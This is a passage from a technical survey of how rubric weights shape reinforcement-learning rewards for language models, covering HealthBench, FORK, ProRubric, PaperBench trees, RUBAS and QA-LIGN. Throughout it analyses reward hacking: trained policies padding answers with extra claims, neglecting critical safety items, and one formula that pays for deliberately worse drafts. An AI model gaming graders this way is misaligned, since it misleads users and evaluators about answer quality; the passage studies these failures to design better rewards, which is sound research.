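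No published study seems to have measured how closely physicians agree on HealthBench points. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) instead examines their agreement on whether an answer meets an item. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians graded the answer, and no physician graded the same case twice, so the study can't separate lasting differences of opinion from one-off inconsistency. In its statistical model, differences between physicians and between items left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. Physicians who disagree about a yes-or-no verdict may well disagree about a number from 1 to 10, but these results don't show by how much.

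*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for ranking one item above another. It therefore generates its own items from clinical guidelines and a standard system for grading medical evidence. The objection is fair, since a 7 given without a reason can't be checked. But strong evidence for a claim doesn't make the claim important to a particular patient, so guidelines alone would not determine the point values.

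Expert input may matter more for the wording of the items than for their weights. *ClinAlign* (2026) compared rubrics drafted by a model with versions that physicians had edited. Training on the edited rubrics gave better results, with some of the largest gains on HealthBench. *ClinAlign* attributes the improvement to edits that removed ambiguity and corrected badly specified items.

### Training on physician points

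Ye and colleagues used the physicians' points directly as the GRPO reward for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They tested it on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Model | HealthBench Hard score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained with a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with the policy judging its own answers | 0.486 |
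| The same, with more random sampling in the judging | 0.500 |

The gain appeared on a test graded by a different model, which matters because a policy that grades itself could learn to be generous. Qwen3-32B was already generous before training, giving its own answers 0.288 on the same test, nearly twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them.

Supervised training on HealthBench's ideal answers had the opposite effect. With a different grader and the model's reasoning mode switched off, the score fell from 0.199 to 0.0004. If the program clipped each answer's score at zero, the 0.0004 means that nearly every answer scored zero or less. If it clipped only the mean, positive and negative scores could have cancelled out.

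In the self-judging run, HealthBench scores for completeness and context awareness improved significantly, while the score for communication quality fell as answers became longer and less readable. This may be because few rubric items concerned communication quality, only 9.1% in the test conversations that improved and 6.0% in the others. If the training rubrics were similar, a policy could gain more reward by adding content than it lost by being less clear, whatever points the physicians gave each communication item.

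These results show that a reward based on physician points can produce a large improvement on other HealthBench conversations. Ye and colleagues didn't train on the same items with equal weights, so it's unclear whether the points caused the improvement. The test also came from the same benchmark as the training data, so some of the gain may reflect the kinds of criteria common in HealthBench rubrics.

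Results from Mahmoud and colleagues strengthen that concern. They had GPT-5.4 compare answers from trained and untrained policies without showing it a rubric. It consistently preferred the trained policies on completeness, but in every main run it came to prefer the untrained policy on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. The decline was steeper with weaker judges. A lack of penalties for padding may partly explain this.

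The effect of the points could be tested directly by training on HealthBench twice, once with the points and once with every positive item at +1 and every negative item at −1. The expected difference is small, so the test would need repeated runs. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a suitable design, with 4,000 randomly chosen conversations for training, 1,000 for testing and five random seeds.

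### Health-SCORE: equal weights graded against expert points

Yang and colleagues come close to such a test, although their main aim was to reduce the cost of writing rubrics. They grouped similar physician-written items from HealthBench's health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes and interpreting lab results. Experts refined the groups, and the team wrote one general item for each, 29 in total. For each prompt, a language model rates the relevance of every general item from 1 to 5, and their program keeps the items rated above a threshold, an average of 11.5 per prompt.

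Every selected item has the same weight in the training reward:

reward = (desirable items met − faults committed) / number of selected items

Unsafe advice therefore lowers the reward by as much as using the correct headings for a clinical note raises it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores differences in severity. They graded the trained policies with the physicians' original items and points.

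Despite the equal weights, Health-SCORE performed about as well as training on the physicians' own rubrics. It did better than training on a single generic instruction, on five fixed items, or on rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Yang and colleagues report scores of 0.278 with the generic instruction, 0.321 with the GPT-4.1 rubrics and 0.345 with Health-SCORE. The gap between the last two scores is uncertain because the health data tasks contain only 477 conversations for training and testing together. If 150 of these were used for testing and the standard deviation were 0.3 per conversation, each average would have a standard error of about 0.024, the same size as the gap.

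Choosing which items to include had a much larger effect. Using all 29 items for every prompt reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.345 to 0.051, and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 0.416 to 0.279. Leaving out an irrelevant item is the same as giving it a weight of zero, but these drops are not clear evidence that weights matter, because the program also puts the selected items in the policy's prompt. A small model may have struggled to follow 29 instructions at once, many of them irrelevant.

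The same problem affects the comparison with physician rubrics. Health-SCORE's general items can guide the policy during testing, while physician items written for one conversation aren't available for a new one. Even without training, GPT-5's context awareness score rose from 0.23 to 0.50 and its communication score from 0.54 to 0.65 when Yang and colleagues included the general items in its prompt.

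In the trained 32-billion-parameter model, Health-SCORE improved accuracy, instruction following and completeness, while communication quality was similar across methods. The answers also became shorter, averaging 364 tokens, compared with 683 before training and 425 after training on the physicians' rubrics.

The last figure conflicts with the result from Ye and colleagues, whose model's answers grew longer when trained on physician points. The difference in tasks may explain the conflict. When the request is to reformat a clinical note, an answer scores better if it adds nothing, and in one printed example the untrained model lost points for inventing examination findings. The training methods also differed, because only Yang and colleagues penalised the policy for drifting from a reference model. Physician points alone therefore don't determine whether a policy learns to write longer answers.

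## How penalties and positive points trade off in training

A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might go wrong. An answer about a sore throat should mention fluids, pain relief and when to see a doctor. It could also make any of thousands of false statements, repeat itself or drift off the subject. Most rubrics therefore consist mainly of presence items, which check whether the answer contains something, with few absence items, which check whether it avoids something, such as errors or needless content.

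Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Presence items held 90.2% of the weight and absence items 8.6%. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

During training, the share of presence items the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Even with the stronger training judge, medical answers grew to 2.8 times their original length. Three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they graded without it. Answers that met more presence items tended to be longer and make more claims, while absence items showed no such pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence for the cause correlational.

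### When an extra claim stops paying

Suppose an extra sentence has a 50% chance of meeting a 5-point item that the answer would otherwise miss. Its expected gain is 2.5 points. The rubric also deducts 8 points if the answer contains a false statement. If the judge catches every false statement, the expected deduction is 8 times the probability that the sentence is false. Adding the sentence therefore raises the expected reward only if that probability is below 2.5/8, or about 31%.

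In general, let g be the chance of meeting the item, w its points, v the size of the penalty and d the chance that a false sentence triggers the penalty. The break-even error probability is

e = g w / (d v)

This formula applies when the judge gives credit even if the sentence is false, as it might for an item that only asks the answer to mention a topic. If only true sentences earn credit, and g is the chance that a true sentence meets the item, the break-even point becomes g w / (g w + d v).

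| Chance that a false sentence triggers the penalty | Break-even if false sentences earn credit | Break-even if only true sentences earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 24% |
| 50% | 63% | 38% |
| 25% | Always pays | 56% |
| 0% | Always pays | 100% |

The low rows are realistic for narrow penalty items, since an item about one drug interaction doesn't penalize a wrong dose. Judge errors weaken penalties further by reducing what Fan and colleagues call an item's reward gain. If the judge flags 60% of faulty answers and 20% of clean ones, an 8-point penalty separates the two by only 3.2 points on average.

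A broad penalty for false statements has a different weakness because it applies only once per answer. If each sentence has an independent 10% chance of being false, a 20-sentence answer has only a 12% chance of being free of errors. Even with a perfect judge, a 21st sentence adds just 0.1 points to the expected penalty, compared with 0.8 for the first, so a 2% chance of earning 5 points makes it worth adding. If every answer in the rollout group contains an error, the penalty has no effect on the advantages.

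Accurate padding can also raise the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that adding correct, relevant material that no rubric item required raised the reward for medical answers by 22.7 points out of 100. The same edit lowered the pass rate on a separate redundancy check by 25 percentage points.

### Heavier penalties or a precision score?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggested reweighting different kinds of rubric item as a next step. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, compared reweighting with a remedy that scores every sentence. They describe the usual rubric reward as a measure of recall (how much of the desired content an answer includes). It largely ignores precision (how much of the answer is correct and needed).

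The reweighting method is written into the judge's prompt. For each answer, the judge marks the items, identifies the absence items and gives each of those a new weight, never lower than the old one. The prompt includes the rule that the penalty for a violation should be at least as large as what the answer could gain by meeting more of the presence items that the absence item protects. A ban on incorrect statements can therefore weigh several times as much as any other item.

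Given the weight shares from Mahmoud and colleagues, absence items would need about 10.5 times their original weight to match the total weight of the presence items. The judge's prompt doesn't specify the size of the increase, so the judge chooses it, and the actual weights may have been much smaller. The judge also sets the weights separately for each answer, so the same item can have different weights for two answers to the same prompt.

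Their own method, FORK, calculates precision as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each.
2. The judge matches each rubric item that the answer meets to the sentences that meet it. Each item has one unit of credit, shared equally among its sentences, so four sentences that meet the same item get a quarter each.
3. The judge sets a credit threshold for the answer. A sentence below it counts as unnecessary.
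4. The judge checks every sentence for factual errors.
5. Precision is the fraction of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F = (1 + β²) P R / (β² P + R)

A value of β above 1 gives recall more weight. With β = 1, the formula is equivalent to 2/F = 1/P + 1/R, where F is the reward, P is precision and R is recall. Suppose 10 of an answer's 20 sentences are necessary and correct, so 1/P = 2, and recall is 0.40. Adding a useless or false sentence raises 1/P to 2.1. A useless sentence always lowers the reward, but a false one that the judge credits with satisfying a rubric item raises the reward if it brings recall above 0.417. Adding a true and necessary sentence would instead lower 1/P to 1.91, so for the same rubric credit it always results in a higher reward than adding a false one.

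Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts with each reward. GPT-5.4 then graded the answers and, without a rubric, compared them with the untrained model's.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Length | Wins against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | |
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Weighted sum plus two general items on necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
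| Heavier absence items | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK did far better than giving absence items more weight. Reweighting barely changed the length and slightly reduced precision. Reweighting's win rate rose by 5.4 points here, but on HealthBench prompts it fell from 7.1% to 6.3%, while FORK's reached 74.1%.

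The lengths are apparently in characters, because training used a 2,000-token limit. At four or five characters per token, answers from the policies trained on weighted sums were close to that limit and might have grown longer without it. In one example about coughs and allergies, the policy answers the question, signs off, and then repeats much the same advice several times.

GPT-5.4 also rated factual correctness from 1 to 7. The untrained model scored 4.90, the weighted-sum policy 3.77 and the FORK policy 4.81. For conciseness, the scores were 5.58, 1.14 and 4.49. FORK prevented most of the decline on both measures, but its scores were still lower than the untrained model's. Completeness did improve, from 4.83 to 5.73.

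The gap may exist because the two rewards treat partial improvement differently. If a revision corrects three of an answer's four false sentences, it still fails an item that forbids errors, whatever that item weighs. Under FORK, each correction can raise precision. FORK also checks every sentence, while reweighting only strengthens the few absence items already in the rubric.

The precision figures favour FORK because they measure almost the same thing as its training reward. The win rates are a more independent test, and there training on the judge's overall preference did nearly as well as FORK. FORK beat that method more clearly on recall. With β = 1.25, FORK matched the weighted sum's recall of 35.8% with answers less than half as long. In science, the same setting reduced recall on an outside benchmark from 64.4% to 58.9%, so shorter answers sometimes cover less.

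Compensation also occurred when Ryu and colleagues took a simple average of precision and recall. High precision made up for missing content, and recall fell to 26.2%.

### Why easy items win over a critical one

Compensation does the most harm when an answer misses a critical item, one that should make the whole answer fail if missed, but recovers the points on other items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces this to the expected reward, sum_j w_j p_j / W, where p_j is the policy's chance of meeting item j. Raising p_j by 0.01 adds 0.01 × w_j / W to the expected reward, no matter how difficult that improvement is. When two items have equal weights, the policy therefore gains more reward for the same amount of change by improving on the easier one.

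The paper presents this as an argument about the reward, not a proof of what the training algorithm will do. GRPO's pass-rate factor supports the same conclusion. With equal weights, if the policy makes the right triage decision in 5% of its answers and gives routine advice in 50%, the coefficient for routine advice is more than five times as large.

To test the consequences, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade it on two sets of HealthBench items. Coverage is the score on the items written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on consensus items that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness showed the fall described earlier, from 54.1 to 26.0. In repeated runs, appropriateness dropped by about 20 points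 in the first 50 of 300 training steps.

For the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and failed both physician items. A response fails one of these items if its emergency referral is so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

The size of the loss depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1 when scored by a model from the same family as the training judge. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained medical model in 66% and 94% of decided pairs, respectively, but both preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing. Compensation is therefore more harmful in some domains than in others. In writing, a separate appropriateness score rose by 16 points after training on a weighted sum.

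### Changing only the aggregation

The researchers then kept the rubric items and the optimiser fixed and changed how the judge's marks became a reward. Their "grouped" control sorts the items into two to five groups and awards a group's combined weight only if all its items hold. Their proposed method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, such as one for delaying urgent care.

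Suppose a group contains three 8-point items, which the policy meets independently with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 20%. Under a weighted sum, raising any of these probabilities by 10 percentage points adds 0.8 points to the expected reward. If the group instead earns its 24 points only when all three items are met, the same increase adds 24 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.43 points for either easy item and 24 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.94 points for the hard one.

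The next table gives averages over three training runs for each trained model. The length is in thousands of characters.

| Medical training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3.0 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11.7 |
| Half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6.8 |
| Critical items tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12.4 |
| Strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4.1 |
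| Same items, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10.4 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10.7 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9.8 |

Cutting the length by 42% hardly improved appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The drift penalty preserved most of the original score, but mainly by keeping the policy from learning much. Grouping the same items recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and asking for one overall score recovered 10.7. Both also increased coverage.

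These results support the claim that the weighted sum causes part of the loss. They don't fully isolate the effect of the arithmetic, because the judge's task changed too. In the grouped version, the judge read several items together and returned one verdict, and in the overall version it rated the whole answer. Multiplying the original item-by-item verdicts would have been a cleaner test. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts the item scores after the judge assigns them, using a graph of how the items depend on each other.

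No method in the table raised coverage substantially while keeping appropriateness near 54. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. Its answers were also still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

### How heavy must a critical item be?

Let w be the weight of a critical item and S the total size of all the other weights. An answer that misses the critical item can gain at most S points on the others, so it is guaranteed to score below every answer that meets the critical item only if w is greater than S. The critical item therefore needs more than half of the total weight.

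Suppose a rubric has k critical items. For an answer that meets all of them to always outscore one that misses any, each critical item must outweigh all the lesser items combined. The lesser items then share less than 1/(k + 1) of the total weight, which is less than 20% when there are four critical items.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a rubric about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, with 32 items worth 233 points. One 10-point item asks for concrete urgent warning signs. The other 31 items are worth 223 points, so if this item is the critical one, its weight must rise more than 22-fold to guarantee that an answer that meets it outscores any answer that doesn't.

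A smaller weight can produce the right order most of the time. The rough calculation in the table below assumes that the other items are unrelated and worth 7.2 points each, that 35% of answers meet each of them, and that half of answers meet the critical item.

| Critical item's weight | Share of total weight | Chance that an answer missing it beats one meeting it | Its share of reward variance | Advantage gained by meeting one other item |
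|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 36% | 6% | 0.36 |
| 30 | 12% | 13% | 38% | 0.30 |
| 60 | 21% | 1% | 71% | 0.20 |
| 224 | 50% | 0% | 97% | 0.06 |

Under these assumptions, a weight of 60 would nearly always rank the answers correctly while leaving a useful signal from the other items. The weight would have to be higher if answers that miss the critical item tend to do better on the rest, as padded answers might. A weight of 224 guarantees the correct order, but meeting another item then affects the advantage only about a sixth as much as with the original weights. By Bhattarai and colleagues' error formula, random judge errors would also add about eight times as much variance to the normalised reward as with the original weights.

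When every answer in a group misses the critical item, the other items determine every advantage, even though the critical item has 224 points and half the weight. The policy can then learn to pad its answers.

The tripled weights in the training experiment were far below the bound. The researchers tagged 13.5% of items as critical, gave formatting and duplicate items a weight of zero, and turned items that asked for needless tests into small penalties. In a 30-item rubric, this leaves about four critical items and 20 ordinary ones. If the original weights were equal, each critical item would need about 20 times the weight of an ordinary item to guarantee the right order. The experiment shows that a moderate increase failed, but not whether a much larger one would work.

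A hard veto instead discards the weighted sum. The gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* is an example, and it also sets the reward to zero for repetition loops.

Another result suggests that the choice of item can matter more than extra weight on the existing ones. The researchers added one item to the ordinary weighted sum, with between a sixth and a third of the new total weight, that checked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping, and coverage rose from 32.1 to 33.7. The researchers don't count this as part of their method because the new item is nearly the same as the physician items used in the test. Even so, the judge still marked each item separately and the reward was still a weighted sum, so a heavy item can reduce the damage if it describes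 the quality that the rubric leaves out.

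## Weighted rubric trees

An expert can weigh a dozen rubric items against each other, but not a thousand. A weighted tree breaks the weighting into many small comparisons. The rubric writer divides the task into a few broad requirements, then keeps dividing each into narrower ones. At each division, the writer only decides how much the parts matter relative to each other. The judge scores the leaves, which are the items that aren't divided further.

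*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether AI agents can replicate the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves, from 69 in the smallest to 1,963 in the largest. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. The writers kept dividing the requirements until they estimated that an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes.

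Each node in the tree has a weight relative to the other nodes with the same parent. The weight reflects how important the node is, not how difficult it is to achieve. The judge gives every leaf a 0 or a 1. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the score at the top of the tree is the submission's final score.

There are three kinds of leaves. Code leaves check whether the program appears to implement something correctly, execution leaves check whether a step ran, and result leaves check whether the output reproduces a finding. Replication means matching the results, but Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds so that agents could earn partial credit. Only 566 of the leaves, or 7%, check results. The largest rubric has 1,815 execution leaves and 22 result leaves, so in a plain average of its leaves, results would count for about 1% of the score.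 A tree lets the rubric's writer give results a larger share, even if few leaves check them.

### A leaf's overall weight

To find how much one leaf counts, start at the top of the tree and replace each node's score with the weighted average of its children's scores, until only the judge's verdicts remain. The result is an ordinary weighted sum:

score = sum_l W_l c_l

where c_l is the verdict on leaf l. The leaf's overall weight W_l is the product, over every node on the path from the top down to the leaf, of

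node's weight / total weight of the node and its siblings

The top node itself is left out of the product. The overall weights of all the leaves add up to 1.

Suppose a small rubric has three branches, for code, execution and results, and the leaves within each branch have equal weights.

| Branch | Branch weight | Leaves | Branch's share, flat average | Branch's share, tree | Each leaf, flat average | Each leaf, tree |
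|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 | 8 | 57% | 40% | 0.071 | 0.05 |
| Execution | 1 | 2 | 14% | 20% | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| Results | 2 | 4 | 29% | 40% | 0.071 | 0.10 |

For example, a code leaf's overall weight is 2/5 × 1/8 = 0.05.

An agent that writes all the code but never runs it scores 8/14 = 0.57 in the flat average and 0.40 in the tree. Another agent meets three code leaves, both execution leaves and two result leaves. It scores 7/14 = 0.50 in the flat average and 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.55 in the tree, so the tree reverses the two agents' ranking.

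Suppose the writer splits every code leaf into two, and each agent either meets both halves or fails both. In the flat average, code's share rises from 57% to 73%, and the scores become 0.73 and 0.45. In the tree, code's share stays at 40% and the scores don't change. A tree would also have fixed the earlier boiler example, where splitting the cost item into three tripled the weight on costs.

The protection only covers splits inside a branch, so adding a fourth branch with a weight of 1 would still cut code's share from 40% to 33%. A branch also divides its weight among its leaves, so when the writer describes a requirement in detail, each detail gets a small weight. If the results branch had one leaf instead of four, that leaf would be worth 0.40, eight times as much as a code leaf.

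Since the score is still a weighted sum, credit on some leaves compensates for failure on others. *PaperBenchX* (UniPat AI, 2026) extended the idea to 93 replication tasks in fields such as chemistry, photonics and robotics, with 3,168 items. The ten agent set-ups averaged between 28% and 59%, and even the most successful scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. Agents often built and ran a model but failed to show that the results supported the paper's claim.

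Branch weights have a large effect when an agent is much better at one branch than another. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of their benchmark that grades only the code leaves, in effect giving every other leaf a weight of zero. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one, and its scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48.

### A fixed share of the reward, but not of the learning signal

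Starace and colleagues used their trees to grade finished work, not to train models. Marking one submission cost about $66 at early-2025 prices, so with a rollout group of 16, judging alone would have cost over $1,000 per update on a single paper. The formula would still work as a training reward, and the earlier results on GRPO indicate how it would behave.

Each code leaf in the example affects the advantage half as much as an execution or result leaf with the same pass rate. If half the answers meet each leaf and the leaves are unrelated, meeting one more code leaf raises an answer's advantage by 0.35, compared with 0.53 under the flat average. Meeting one more execution or result leaf raises it by 0.71. The policy therefore gets a weaker signal about each individual code requirement.

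A branch's share of the reward variance also differs from its share of the weight. If a branch has a share V of the total weight, split equally among n unrelated leaves, it contributes V² v / n to the variance, where v is the variance of one leaf's verdicts. If the leaves always agree, it contributes V² v.

| Branch | Share of weight | Share of variance, all leaves unrelated | Share of variance, leaves within a branch always agree |
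|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40% | 25% | 44% |
| Execution | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| Results | 40% | 50% | 44% |

When the leaves are unrelated, code and execution contribute equally to the differences between answers, although the writer gave code twice the weight, because passes and failures among the code leaves average out. Splitting each code leaf into two unrelated ones would lower code's share of the variance from 25% to 14%, while its share of the weight stayed at 40%. So a tree fixes a topic's share of the grade, but the topic's influence on learning still depends on how finely the writer divides it.

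Standardising each branch's score within the rollout group, as *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* proposes for its dimensions, would remove this dependence. Balancing categories also improved results in the experiments on POW3R, a scheme whose weights change during training.

Leaves in different branches can also depend on each other. In the OpenAI benchmark, a submission fails every execution and result leaf if it lacks a script that runs the whole experiment. Those leaves hold 60% of the weight in the example, so omitting that one file could lower the score more than failing every code leaf would.

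### RUBAS: a two-level tree in training

Much smaller trees have worked as training rewards. *RUBAS*, the study of safety training for AI agents, sorts yes-or-no items into four dimensions: tool use, the arguments (inputs) that the agent passes to its tools, the final response, and helpfulness. Each dimension's score is a weighted average of its items, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The reward is a weighted average of the dimensions, with different weights for harmful, sensitive and benign tasks:

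| Task | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 (50%) | 0.5 (8%) | 2.5 (42%) | 0 |
| Sensitive | 2.5 (29%) | 2.0 (24%) | 1.5 (18%) | 2.5 (29%) |
| Benign | 0.5 (11%) | 0.5 (11%) | 0.5 (11%) | 3.0 (67%) |

The percentages apply when every dimension with a non-zero weight is in use. A task's rubric can switch a dimension off, and the others then share its weight. The researchers also marked some items as non-negotiable. If the agent violates one, the whole dimension gets a penalty score, regardless of the other items.

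Training with this reward cut the average risk score of Qwen3-8B on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. A simple rule-based reward cut it to 24.2%, and a reward from a separate safety model to 26.0%. The agent's score for using tools correctly fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. None of these comparisons used the same items in a flat list, so they don't show whether the two-level structure helped.

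The comparison described earlier did test the top-level weights. On safety, the fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher than weights the judge wrote for each task. The 3.0-point gain came from GLM-4.7-Flash, the model whose training collapsed under two of the competing rewards. The study apparently ran each version once, so the smaller differences could be chance. The practical reason to use fixed weights is that they are simpler and easier to reproduce, with no visible loss in performance.

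Removing a whole dimension had larger effects. The full reward gave Qwen3-8B a safety score of 84.1% and a usefulness score of 79.5%.

| Dimension removed | Change in safety | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Response | −12.0 | Almost none |
| Tool use | −5.7 | Almost none |
| Arguments | +6.2 | −3.8 |
| Helpfulness | Slight gain | −2.1 |

The sizes of these changes don't follow the weights. Harmful tasks made up 85% of the training data, and tool use had the largest weight on those tasks, but removing it lowered the safety score less than half as much as removing the response dimension did. Arguments had only 8% of the weight on harmful tasks, but removing them raised the safety score slightly more than removing tool use lowered it. One possible reason for the small effect of removing tool use is that an agent that refuses a harmful request usually also avoids the forbidden tools,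 so the response items may teach much of what the tool items would.

### QA-LIGN: minimums and caps instead of averages

A tree that only takes weighted averages can be rewritten as a flat list with the right weights, so a tree adds something only if some of its nodes use another rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a two-level tree of this second kind for its grouped rewards, which gave credit only if a whole group of items held. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses the term "hierarchical aggregation" for a weighted sum of one flat list, with the gate on essential items described earlier, rather than for a tree.

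Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, trained on a deeper hierarchy, with 167 questions in 40 dimensions under three principles: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward for an answer works as follows:

1. Some questions are yes-or-no gates for serious violations. If an answer fails any gate in a dimension, that dimension scores −1.
2. Otherwise, the dimension's score is its lowest grade, where A counts as 1, B as 0.5, C as 0.1, D as −0.5 and F as −1.
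3. Each principle's score is the average of its dimensions.
4. The reward is the harmlessness score or the average of the three principles, whichever is lower.

Taking the lowest grade keeps high grades from offsetting a low one within a dimension. Grades of A, A and C give 0.1 instead of an average of 0.7, and only raising the C can increase the score.

The last step makes the weight on harmlessness depend on the answer. The weight is 1 when the harmlessness score is below the average of the honesty and helpfulness scores, and 1/3 otherwise. For example, if an answer scores 0.1 for harmlessness, 0.9 for honesty and 0.8 for helpfulness, the average of all three is 0.6, but the reward is 0.1, and making the answer more helpful would not raise it.

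Dineen and colleagues write that a single safety violation caps the reward, but the averaging in step 3 weakens this protection. If 13 harmlessness dimensions apply and an answer scores −1 in one because it fails a gate but 1 in the others, its harmlessness score is (12 − 1)/13 = 0.85. The answer can therefore receive a high reward despite a serious violation.

The training reward has one more layer, because the policy writes a draft, criticises it and then writes a revision. Let R1 be the draft's reward and R2 the revision's. The total is R1 + R2, plus 10 times the improvement if the revision is better, or minus the decline if it is worse. This simplifies to

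- 11 R2 − 9 R1 if the revision is better than the draft
- 2 R2 if it is not

If the revision scores 0.6, the total reward is 3.0 when the draft scores 0.4 and 10.2 when the draft scores −0.4. The draft's weight is negative whenever the revision improves on it, so the policy can earn more by writing a worse draft first. Dineen and colleagues report that harmful drafts persisted after 100 training steps and expect longer training to fix this, but the formula encourages such drafts.

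The revisions became safer. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose safety training had been undone, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The comparison models learned to favour a safety-trained model's answers through DPO, the preference method described earlier.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded, six safety benchmarks | Attacks that succeeded, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused |
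|---|---|---|---|
| QA-LIGN, 100 steps | 18.7% | 51.8% | 0.67% |
| DPO, 100 steps | 34.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| DPO, 800 steps | 18.4% | 43.0% | 6.5% |

After 100 steps, the hierarchical reward did far better than DPO and refused fewer harmless requests, although DPO overtook it on HarmBench with eight times as many steps. The two methods differ in their training signal, their algorithm and the use of revisions, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of the hierarchy. The right way to test that effect would have been to compare the hierarchical reward with a plain average of the 167 questions.

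### The same verdicts with and without a tree

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the aggregation, keeping the items and the judge's verdicts the same, and counted how often the better of two answers got the higher score. In the flat version, a language model rated each leaf's importance from 1 to 5. The flat and tree versions each also had a variant that used the correlation-based weights from RRD.

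| Aggregation | DeepSeek judge | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Flat, RRD weights | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree, RRD weights | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The tree scored 0.60 points lower than the flat sum with one judge and 1.67 points lower with the other. With the RRD weights, it scored 0.33 points higher with the first judge and 1.94 points lower with the second. These differences are small, as Rozeboom's formula would suggest, because when the verdicts are identical, the tree changes only the weights.

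The experiment didn't involve training. It also measured only which answer scored higher, while GRPO depends on the sizes of the differences too. The result doesn't contradict the earlier example about splitting items, because the flat version already had importance scores that could correct for a topic with too many items. A tree can help more when the alternative is equal weights.

Trees were more useful at other stages. When a model wrote rubrics by repeatedly dividing requirements, its items covered 57.4% of the experts' items, compared with 52.2% when it wrote a flat list in one attempt. Much of that gain came from the extra attempts, since averaging over an equal number of flat lists gave 56.8%. With a different judge of coverage, the three figures were 43.9%, 42.1% and 41.1%.

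The tree also gave the judge useful context for individual items. Qian and colleagues edited good answers so that they violated chosen items, then asked the judge to find exactly those violations. Showing the judge the path from the top of the tree to each leaf raised its success rate by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. Letting it work down the tree and skip branches that looked fine lowered the rate by up to 7.5 points, because when it wrongly skipped a branch, it missed every violation below.

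Based on these results, their own rubric-writing method uses a tree to develop the items, then discards the tree and gives each leaf its own weight. When they trained Qwen3-4B with the resulting rubrics, its HealthBench score rose from 38.1 to 38.9 with reasoning mode on and from 34.9 to 35.2 with it off. Rubrics from three other sources changed the scores by at most 0.5 points. These effects are all small, and because the test compared only sources of rubrics, it doesn't show whether flat sums work better than trees.

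### GEAR: credit that depends on other items

A tree records which topic an item belongs to, but not whether the item should still earn credit when another item fails. Starace and colleagues noticed this gap and suggested dependency graphs as future work. Their trees place dependent items later among their siblings, but don't specify which earlier items are necessary.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* builds such graphs and trains with them. For each prompt, a model links pairs of items before training starts, and the links stay the same for every answer. The method, called GEAR, has three kinds of link, each with a factor that says how much of an item's credit survives if the item it depends on fails:

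- Weak prerequisite: 0.6.
- Strong prerequisite: 0.2.
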